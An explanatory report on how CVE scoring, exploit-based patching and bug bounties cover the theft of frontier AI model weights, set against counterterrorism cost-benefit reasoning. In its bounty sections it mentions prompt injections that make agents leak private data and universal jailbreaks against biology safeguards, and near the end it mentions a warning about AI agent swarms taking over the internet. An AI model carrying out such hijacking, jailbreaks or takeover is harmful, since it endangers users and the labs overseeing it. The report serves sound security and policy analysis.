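The flaw's CVE number is CVE-2026-20253. Hundreds of organisations, including many software makers, can assign these numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require them to judge whether a product has a weakness that someone could exploit to read data, alter it or make it unavailable. They don't need evidence of an attack, and they should normally accept that a flaw exists if the product's maker does.

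An analyst, usually at the software maker, then works out a CVSS base score using a formula maintained by FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has analysts record how an attacker could reach the flaw, what obstacles there are, and how badly a successful attack would affect the system and others connected to it. Analysts assume the attacker knows everything about the flaw, so this step doesn't require an attack either. Recast Software lists the Splunk flaw as critical, the label for scores of 9 and above.

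The EPSS estimate does depend on evidence about attackers. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical model that learns from past attacks which kinds of flaw attackers use. Published exploit code is one of its many inputs. EPSS estimated an 88.17% chance that attackers would exploit the Splunk flaw within 30 days.

Only the KEV list requires an actual attack. CISA accepts a flaw if it has a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear instructions for dealing with it. Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV* quotes the agency's definition, which requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, so a proof of concept is not enough. Splunk confirmed a small number of real attacks on one flaw, for example, and CISA added it to the list.

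US civilian agencies have to act on the list. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on June 10, sets the urgency of each fix by four questions:

1. Can the public reach the affected machine?
2. Is the flaw on the KEV list?
3. Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

Agencies have three days in the most urgent cases. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is requiring matching rules by December 7. None of the four questions is about what is stored on the machine.

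### Two servers with the same score

A flaw's CVSS base score is the same whether the affected server holds a lab's model weights or its canteen menu, because FIRST designed the score to stay constant wherever people install the product. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a device that might sit in a high-security government facility or provide Wi-Fi at a music festival. Software makers usually publish only the base score, since they don't know where their customers will use the product.

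The lab can adjust the score for each server, but mostly downwards. The guide's example is a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a device over a network, which scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall and to 8.6 if people can use it only from its own console. A lab that isolated the server holding its weights would give the flaw a lower score there than on a server open to the internet. The lower score is reasonable as a measure of how easy the attack is, but the lab can't then raise it to reflect how valuable the weights are.

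The lab can rate its need to keep each server's data confidential as low, medium or high. The standard score already assumes high, so giving the weights that rating would change nothing. Rating the menu low would reduce the menu server's score, which would at least put the weights first. The top rating is for losses that would be catastrophic for the organisation or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. A payroll database might qualify as easily as the weights, and the definition doesn't mention harm to the public.

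CVSS lets users record that an attack could injure people, but only for attacks that alter data or disrupt a system. Theft only copies data, so the option doesn't cover it. Analysts must also count only outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve, which would probably exclude what a state might do with a stolen model a year later on its own computers.

The scale also ends at 10, so a flaw that already scores 9.3 can gain only 0.7 however much harm it could do. Even a 10 may reflect only a lack of information. When a software maker publishes no details about a flaw, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database assume the worst and score it 10.0, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. The same page says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and FIRST tells users to consider lost money and threatened lives separately. The score does what its designers intended, but it is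 a mistake to use it to compare the total harm that two attacks could do.

### Which kinds of theft could receive a CVE number?

A flaw can't get onto the KEV list without a CVE number, so the rules for assigning numbers determine which threats the other tools can cover. The table applies those rules to RAND's nine groups of attacks on model weights. Some answers are matters of judgement, because the rules leave difficult cases to the organisations that assign the numbers.

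| Kind of attack | Number in RAND's list | Could it receive a CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes, once someone discloses the flaw |
| Misusing existing log-ins | 4 | Rarely; a tricked employee is not a flaw in a product, but an unsafe default setting can be |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Often, if the fault is in a security product |
| Going around the main security system | 3 | Rarely; a forgotten copy of the weights is the lab's own mistake |
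| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Some; the Copilot flaw EchoLeak has a number, but distillation only asks a model questions |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Rarely |
| Physical access | 7 | Only if the product claims to resist that kind of attack |
| Supply chain | 3 | Sometimes; the rules allow a number for a product that someone has made malicious |
| Human intelligence | 5 | No |

Isolated networks, physical access and human intelligence account for 15 of the 38 attacks, and few of those could receive a number. A team that took all its work from the lists would do almost nothing about them. Fixing listed flaws can still make these attacks harder, because a spy with a junior job at a lab may need a software flaw to get from an ordinary laptop to the weights.

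A zero-day can't have a number while only the attackers using it know about it. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on undisclosed flaws. They found 18 such flaws, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. On average, attackers had used them for about ten months before disclosure. The search could find only attacks that left traces in the records of ordinary antivirus software, so a state that used a zero-day against a single lab might keep it secret for longer.

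### More entries than anyone can analyse

The lists grew very quickly in 2026. CVE submissions had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), which runs the National Vulnerability Database. Its staff used to aim to enrich every entry by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. They enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but still fell behind.

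On April 15, 2026, NIST gave up that aim. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026), NIST now enriches three kinds of flaw, which are those on the KEV list, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software a presidential order classes as critical. It tries to enrich KEV entries within one business day. It still lists other flaws but has no schedule for analysing them, and it moved its backlog of older entries into the same category.

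Two of these three criteria depend on who uses the software or what it does, so the new policy isn't based only on demonstrated attacks. But a flaw in a specialised program for running AI models might meet none of the criteria until somebody exploited it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and lets people request an analysis by email. The organisation that assigned the CVE number may also have already scored the flaw.

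Forecasters expected the growth to continue. In February, FIRST's central forecast for 2026 was 59,427 new CVEs, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that CVEs were running 46.3% above an earlier projection, which must have been lower than the central forecast because 66,000 is only 11% above 59,427. Even the new forecast may be too low, because the database had recorded 45,207 flaws by July 27 (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026), a pace that would produce about 79,000 in a full year.

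Much of the growth comes from better record-keeping. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes most of the unexpected entries up to April to two organisations. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, went from 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, as it assigned numbers to flaws it had already published without them. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 to 837, mainly by numbering flaws that no other organisation had claimed. AI tools are also finding more flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises FIRST's view that more CVEs don't necessarily mean more risk.

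### How many flaws do attackers use?

Attackers use very few of the flaws on record. On May 1, 2026, CISA's KEV list of flaws with confirmed attacks had 1,587 entries, about 0.5% of the 329,934 CVEs that EPSS covered. Gamblin counts a flaw as needing quick action if it is on the KEV list or has an EPSS estimate above 10%. By that standard, only 0.6% of the CVEs expected from GitHub for the rest of the year would need quick action, and 0.7% of those expected from VulnCheck.

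CISA's list leaves out many exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of them against vulnerable computers it runs as bait, and only 12 of those 61 flaws were on CISA's list. VulnCheck sells data on exploited flaws, so it benefits if customers think the free official list is inadequate, though it also offers a basic version of its own list for free.

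In one of the missing cases, attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to break into computers and steal log-in details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Neither flaw was on CISA's list when VulnCheck published its report.

VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws it examined that were discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%. It compares this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit these flaws than others.

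The two percentages measure different things, however. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited over six months divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. About 30% of those exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Most of the AI-discovered flaws are probably much newer, so attackers have had less time to use them. A fair test would compare AI-discovered flaws with others of the same age. Growth in record-keeping also lowers the overall rate, because GitHub's old, minor flaws add to the number of CVEs but rarely to the number exploited.

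VulnCheck is more critical of Anthropic, which reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. Only 126 of these had been published as CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that people have exaggerated the danger so far. But Glasswing began only in April, and evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public. Attackers may also have exploited so few because software makers fixed the flaws first, which was the programme's purpose.

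All these figures count flaws, not the harm that attackers did with them. A flaw that vandals used on a few small websites counts the same as one that a spy used to copy a ministry's files. The figures also depend on which attacks observers can see. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, where security companies can watch large numbers of attacks. A flaw that an attacker used once, against a carefully chosen company, would be much less likely to appear in the data.

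### What a proof of concept changes

Published proofs of concept help predict which flaws criminals will use. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that they had not. Fixing flaws because they had high CVSS scores worked no better than picking flaws at random. A proof of concept was a much better guide, and the sale of an exploit on criminal markets was better still.

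This doesn't prove that proofs of concept cause attacks, since researchers and criminals may both favor the same popular products. But publicity does seem to attract attackers. For the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitraș studied, there were between 2 and 100,000 times as many attacks after disclosure as before. Disclosure allowed defenders to fix those flaws but also made the fixes more urgent.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, is a famous example of the effect of publicity. It became public in April 2014 with a name, a logo and its own website. It let outsiders read pieces of a web server's memory, which could include the private key the site used to prove its identity. The National Vulnerability Database gave it only 5.0 under the version of CVSS then in use, and added a note that the score covered the effect on the server itself, so site owners would have to consider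 for themselves what a thief could do with the stolen data.

People acted quickly despite the low score. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the flaw initially affected between 24% and 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Two days after the announcement, it affected 11%. The name and logo alone can't explain the speed, because Heartbleed was also serious, widespread and easy to test for. The researchers saw the first attempts to exploit it within 22 hours of the announcement.

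Site owners were much slower to deal with thefts that might already have happened. The fix didn't make a stolen key useless, so a careful owner would also have replaced the site's key and certificate. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the same key. By then, outsiders had already proved in a public contest that they could use the flaw to steal a key. Owners could easily check whether their site still had the flaw, but most couldn't tell whether anyone had copied their key. That may be only part of the explanation, because replacing certificates was also extra work.

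### Patching by evidence of attacks

Sorting flaws by evidence of exploitation is a good method for deciding which to fix first. FIRST tested it on data for October 2023, when attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of 139,473 published flaws.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
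| EPSS estimate of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

A team using the CVSS rule would fix about 25 flaws for each one that attackers tried to exploit that month, compared with about 1.5 under the EPSS rule. FIRST runs both systems, so it has no obvious reason to favor either. The EPSS rule misses more exploited flaws, but a team could lower the threshold to catch more of them and still do far less work than under the CVSS rule.

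People who worry about rare catastrophes have little reason to object to patching by evidence. A team that spent its time on 80,000 flaws, most of which attackers would never exploit, would have less time for everything else, including defending against spies. Patching by evidence also gives some protection against states, which often use well-known flaws when those suffice.

The patching queue leaves out any threat without a CVE number, however likely or harmful, so it is a mistake to treat it as a list of everything that could go wrong. A lab can use the queue to decide which of two software flaws to fix first, but not whether to spend the next million dollars on fixing flaws faster or on vetting staff.

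It is hard to know how many organisations make this mistake. Anthropic evidently doesn't rely on the lists alone, since no CVE would have led it to require a second employee's approval for access to its weights. But the lists give managers another result that is easy to count and reward, the percentage of KEVs that a team fixed on time.

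## What do bug bounties reward?

Companies also offer bug bounties, which are standing offers of money to anyone who reports a security flaw and follows the programme's rules. In 2024 Google paid nearly $12 million in bounties, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Unlike a CVSS base score, a bounty can put a higher value on a flaw in a system where an attack would do more harm. But companies usually pay only for flaws that the finder has already shown can be exploited.

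### How a report becomes a payment

To earn a bounty, a bug hunter first has to find a flaw within the programme's scope, which is the list of systems and kinds of attack that the company will pay for. Anthropic's May 2026 rules exclude physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, and phishing or other ways of tricking people.

The company's staff then try to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic asks for detailed steps and a working proof of concept, and may reject theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. If several hunters report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first one whose report it can reproduce. It pays a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

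Finally, reviewers judge how serious the flaw is and look up the reward in a published table. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Google's table, the reward depends on the importance of the affected product and the type of flaw. Reviewers can then raise the reward if, say, the report is well written, or lower it if, say, the attack works only in limited conditions. Most reports don't lead Google to a bug.

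These rules make long projects risky for a hunter. Someone who spends three months on an elaborate attack may find that another hunter has already reported one of its steps, or that the company considers the attack out of scope.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hunter who looks for ordinary flaws earns two $600 rewards in a typical week, or $1,200. Looking only for critical flaws would instead bring a 2% chance each week of a $30,000 reward, worth $600 on average. Tripling that reward to $90,000 would raise the average to $1,800, but the hunter would still have a 36% chance of earning nothing in 50 weeks (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A hunter who needs a steady income might therefore keep looking for ordinary flaws.

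Some real hunters reason this way. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 159 hunters and interviewed 24. Three interviewees chose programmes mainly by their payouts for low- and medium-severity bugs, mostly because they doubted they would find critical ones. Another preferred a programme without "really huge payouts" because knowing it well let them submit more bugs.

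Three other interviewees specialised in high-severity bugs and cared most about the top rewards. The interviews were too few and covered too many different topics to show which approach is more common. In the survey, scope was the most important factor in choosing a programme, ahead of rewards. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because more systems should contain more bugs. More than half of the surveyed hunters spent ten hours a week or less on bounties, which leaves little time for an attack that takes months to develop.

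### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of ways to abuse its products that may not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). One example is a prompt injection that makes a user's AI agent leak private information. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for serious problems that bounty hunters can reproduce consistently and that have a clear fix. Hunters whose tests need a victim must use their own account as the target, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

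In its bug bounty announcement, OpenAI requires a success rate of at least 50% only for prompt injections and the data theft they cause. Under more detailed rules, it will consider less reliable attacks if the result is serious and the hunter can show that it wasn't a fluke. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes these detailed rules but overstates the 50% threshold by criticizing OpenAI for accepting only flaws that meet it.

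The complaint is still partly valid for prompt injections, because an attacker can try the same one on many people. If an injection worked 10% of the time and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried it on 20 people's agents would have an 88% chance of hijacking at least one.

The post also says that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. This is consistent with DIGIT's report, a few days after the launch, that two rewards had averaged $500. If the other four averaged $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it as new in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover about three months of public operation rather than a year.

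The total may be low because hunters found few serious problems, which is the most likely reason according to the post, or because few hunters took part. OpenAI may also have been strict about what it would pay for. Its older security bounty had rewarded 417 bugs by March, with a recent average of about $591, so low average payments are not unique to the safety programme.

OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company sometimes pays for them in private programmes on biological harm. According to the June post, it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many questions) that would make GPT-5.5 answer five dangerous biology questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that make its models answer a similar set of questions. Both companies select participants with relevant experience and require them to sign confidentiality agreements.

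Anthropic has raised its top reward for jailbreaks, which was $15,000 in August 2024, according to the June post. In 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could get past Anthropic's defences against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data through a major product, such as the Gemini app. The programme pays nothing for jailbreaks, and it pays at most $5,000 for theft of a model's weights, according to Expert Insights.

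| Programme | Finding | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, private | Universal jailbreak on biology | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, private | New jailbreak on biology | $35,000 |
| Google, public | Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Google, public | Theft of model weights | $5,000 |

Google offers $5,000 for model theft, but a flaw that exposed a model's weights might earn more, because Google says its reviewers will pay the highest amount available under its abuse and security tables. The $5,000 figure therefore may not show that Google pays less for a more serious attack.

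The biology bounties are evidence that labs will pay more to learn about potentially catastrophic flaws. They can do this because a hunter can demonstrate the flaw by showing a reviewer the model's answers, without anyone having to make a weapon.

### Why many vendors exclude jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are among the easiest flaws to demonstrate, but they often aren't near the top of the lists of what companies pay for, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). Piao, Li and Woods looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Ninety-six had no public way to report a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. The table counts how often those policies included or excluded some of the main kinds of AI-specific flaws.

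| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers) | 1 | 6 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies said they excluded some AI flaws because the flaws had no demonstrable effect on security or could not be reproduced consistently. A hunter therefore needs more than a working demonstration to earn a reward. The company must also consider the result harmful, and it usually wants to be able to fix the flaw.

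Piao and colleagues think companies include model extraction because it threatens their intellectual property. This fits the economic argument that firms focus most on losses they would bear themselves, since a copied model costs its owner money while a jailbreak may mainly harm strangers. The private biology bounties are an exception to this pattern.

The study is only weak evidence that companies take state theft seriously, since just ten policies mentioned model extraction, a term that can also mean copying a model by querying it. Including an attack in a bounty also doesn't show how much the company pays for reports of it or how often anyone submits one.

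Piao and colleagues also compared the bounty policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic papers, and found that the policies lagged behind both. Companies seem to update their bounties after others have drawn attention to a problem, but we can't tell from the comparison whether they were responding to research demonstrations or to real harm.

### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it easy to write a convincing bug report, but somebody still has to check it. If each check takes two hours, a company spends four hours for every real flaw when half of the reports are valid, and 100 hours when only one in 50 is.

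Wang and colleagues date the surge in low-quality AI reports to 2025. In 2026, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports of flaws in open-source software, paused the same year. In July, GitHub split its programme into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

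According to some later accounts, the quality of reports had recovered, but Google was still struggling with bad ones that autumn. On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. It explained that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google did not say how good the other reports were, so its experience doesn't rule out an improvement elsewhere. It has promised an update in early 2027.

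Google had already tried stricter rules. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that in March the company complained about AI reports with made-up explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Other reports identified real coding mistakes, but in parts of a program that an attacker could never reach. Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for some less important flaws.

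These two changes could have different effects on what hunters look for. Requiring stronger proof makes it harder to earn money for a well-reasoned warning about an attack nobody has carried out. Removing small rewards gives hunters less reason to look for minor flaws and more reason to look for serious ones.

Valid reports can be a burden too. Keverenge cites a warning from GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by the flaws AI models were finding, and that this was affecting how it handled Android security fixes. Staff busy with these reports have less time for threats that no bounty hunter will report. Google still pays outsiders to improve the security of its open-source projects, so it rewards them for defence as well as attack.

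### Do higher rewards change what hunters look for?

The best evidence that money can redirect bug hunters comes from Google's main bounty, which covers its websites and online services. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most important products (Tier 0) from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged.

Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied 957 bugs that 487 hunters reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They compared the monthly numbers before and after the change, and also looked at two other Google bounties whose rewards had not changed, including the open-source one that Google later paused. They excluded bugs from special events and grants, and stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools and new rewards at other companies made later results harder to interpret.

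To measure how strongly hunters responded, they calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. Google labelled some reports "high merit" because of their exceptional quality. The monthly number of these rose by 211% and their average reward by 157%, so their elasticity was

211 ÷ 157 ≈ 1.34.

The before and after figures for Tier 0 in the next table are approximate, calculated from the study's other results.

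| Kind of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Hunters went from reporting about one Tier 0 bug every three months to more than three a month. Even at the higher rate, they reported only about 20 in six months, so the confidence interval is very wide, but all of it is above 1. The response for high-severity bugs was much weaker, and hardly different from the response for bugs in general. Severity describes how bad an attack is, while tier describes how important its target is. Google had raised its rewards most for important targets, where the response was strongest.

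Some of this effort seems to have come from less important work. The share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by about 15 percentage points. Experienced hunters found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. If these newcomers had previously worked on other companies' bounties, those companies may have lost some of the effort that Google gained.

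It is less clear whether the higher rewards increased the total number of bugs reported. The monthly average rose by 37%, but that could reflect a trend that had already begun. To check, Wang and colleagues used regression discontinuity, fitting separate trends before and after the change and measuring the jump between them. They estimated a jump of about ten bugs a month, with a confidence interval from eight fewer to 28 more.

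The overall increase also disappeared when they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the total before the company launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024. Publicity for that launch may have produced some of the extra reports. But a large grant in December may have drawn leading bug hunters away from the remaining products, hiding a real increase there. The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained without the cloud products.

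For Tier 0, the estimated jump was 2.3 bugs a month, which would be unlikely to appear by chance. This is the closest the study comes to showing that the rewards caused the change, but it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The researchers knew of no major changes in competing bounties during the period, but they couldn't check every rival or the prices private buyers offered. The number of undiscovered flaws could also have changed as Google updated its software.

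Hunters may take weeks to hear about a higher reward and months to find a serious bug, so a test for a sudden jump can miss their gradual response. The study also couldn't determine whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs without the bounty.

### Could bounties help against state attackers?

Google's experience suggests that a lab could get more help protecting its weights by paying more for flaws in the systems around them. Each flaw it fixed would remove one way a spy might reach the weights. Some bounty hunters, such as those who used Claude to break into ChatGPT, are capable of serious attacks.

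But no bounty lets a hunter carry out a state attack from beginning to end. Anthropic excludes break-ins and insider attacks, which cover most of the 12 attacks that RAND lists under physical access and human intelligence. It also excludes hijacking the outside software that its programs depend on. State attackers can use all of these methods.

Anthropic also tells hunters to do only the minimum needed to prove a flaw exists, and not to download any data. They may combine several flaws to show how serious the result would be, but they can't copy the weights to prove that a thief could. These restrictions are sensible, since a lab can't invite strangers to bribe its staff, and a test copy of the weights could itself leak. But they mean a bounty doesn't test whether the lab would notice a thief moving through its network, or stop the thief from copying the weights.

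States can also outbid bounties. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy and resell ways of attacking software, tend to offer rewards orders of magnitude higher than bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. A hunter who cares only about money would have good reason to sell a suitable zero-day to a broker, who might resell it to an intelligence service.

A lab could offer much more, but the gain might not justify the cost. In the earlier invented example, weight theft would do $50 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear $2 billion. Suppose a $1 million reward led to a fix that cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1.99%. Society's expected loss would fall by $5 million a year, but the lab's would fall by only $200,000. The fix would have to remain useful for five years for the lab to recover the reward.

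If nobody claimed the reward, the lab would learn little about how safe it was from state attackers. Bounty hunters might have found no flaw because the systems were secure, or because the rules barred them from testing the weakest points. An intelligence service that had already found a way in would be very unlikely to report it for a million dollars.

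## When is it right to follow demonstrated attacks?

A lab that pays for a working exploit learns of a real flaw that its engineers can fix, whereas money spent guarding against a hypothetical theft may achieve nothing. People who defend prioritizing demonstrated attacks add that fixing common flaws also hinders spies. Some also think that stolen model weights would be worth less than others fear, or that nobody could protect them at a bearable cost.

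### Planning for a movie plot

In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) objects that planning for a particular scenario works only if planners guess right. If a government spends billions defending subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Even a good guess may just send attackers to a less defended target. Officials plan this way anyway, partly because the public will blame them for failing to protect whatever terrorists attack next.

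However, most of Schneier's examples are responses to real attacks. Airports banned small blades after hijackers used them on September 11, 2001, and American police began searching subway passengers after the 2005 bombings of the London Underground. His objection therefore applies as much to copying past attacks as to imagining future ones. He prefers measures that help whatever the plot is, such as intelligence, investigation and emergency response. After a false alarm about a gunman at Kennedy Airport in 2016, he wrote that police do need training for that general type of scenario.

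A lab can also defend its weights narrowly or broadly. Extra guards at one entrance help only against spies who use that entrance. A limit on how fast data can leave the computing cluster slows any thief who sends the weights out over the network, however they got in.

### What would justify the cost?

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks would justify what the United States spends on counterterrorism. They divide the yearly cost of a defence by the product of the loss from one attack and the share of the risk that the defence removes. The result is how many attacks a year would have to occur without any defences for the spending to break even.

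They estimate that domestic counterterrorism spending rose by $75 billion a year in the decade or so after 2001. The table is based on the assumption that this extra money halves the risk.

| Kind of attack | Loss from each | Attacks a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
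| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States in the 12 years after September 11. These terrorists killed 19 people. Even allowing for plots the authorities stopped, the figures in the first three rows look far out of reach, and Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was probably too large.

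They doubt that the authorities have foiled many serious plots in secret, because police agencies usually publicise their successes, and a Washington Post reporter who asked officials for examples received none. This reasoning applies less well to weight theft, which both the thief and the lab may prefer to keep quiet.

In the last row, the extra spending just covers its cost if terrorists would otherwise explode a nuclear bomb in New York about once every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart think the real likelihood is very small, but their count of past plots is no basis for estimating it. For the largest losses, whether it is right to follow demonstrated attacks therefore depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

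The same is true of the invented example in which weight theft would do $50 billion of harm. Suppose a defence costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of theft. It breaks even when the yearly chance without it is

$100 million ÷ ($50 billion × 0.5) = 0.4%,

or one theft every 250 years. Someone who thinks the defence is a waste of money has to believe that theft is rarer than that. The lack of a demonstration is a poor reason to believe it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes a similar reply to critics who dismiss catastrophic risks from AI as purely hypothetical: the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

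Sceptics can answer that the $50 billion is as speculative as the probability. If supporters of a defence can always imagine a worse catastrophe, they can justify any cost. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, describe how this happened at the US Department of Homeland Security. The department often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore rank above one that terrorists were certain to attack. Multiplying the scores would have given the first target zero.

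### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

American officials have long warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a computer attack as sudden and devastating as Japan's attack on the US naval base in 1941. The best-known warning came in 2012 from Leon Panetta, then the defense secretary. According to Stone's *How Leon Panetta's 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' warning shaped Cyber Command*, the warning influenced the country's cyber strategy for years, so an attack can attract official attention without a demonstration.

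*Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study by the communication scholars Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, traces the phrase from 1991 to 2016. The phrase nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. Most of the warnings came from officials, who were often vague about who would attack and often gave no evidence. The news media repeated the warnings uncritically.

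No cyber Pearl Harbor occurred in those 25 years, which is strong evidence against the view that one was imminent. If the yearly chance had been 20%, the chance of 25 years without one would have been only 0.8²⁵ ≈ 0.4%. But if the yearly chance had been 2%, it would have been about 60%, so the record is only weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. It is even weaker evidence about weight theft, which, unlike a cyber Pearl Harbor, could go unnoticed.

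In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, the lawyer Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the US National Security Agency, defended the warnings by arguing that people should judge adversaries by their capabilities rather than their apparent intentions. This is a reasonable way to find out which attacks are possible, but it can greatly overstate how likely they are, since states have many destructive abilities that they choose not to use. Weight theft differs here too, because a state that blacked out American cities would risk a war, whereas one that secretly copied a model would risk much less.

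*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar dispute from 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, keep control of the machines, or escape the police.

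Martin's questions are a fair test for any scenario, and weight theft does better on them than many. Nobody has publicly shown a state stealing a frontier lab's weights, but most of the 38 methods on RAND's list are known to work. The harm that would follow is harder to specify, so the $50 billion figure deserves more suspicion than the claim that a state could steal the weights.

### How much does ordinary security hinder spies?

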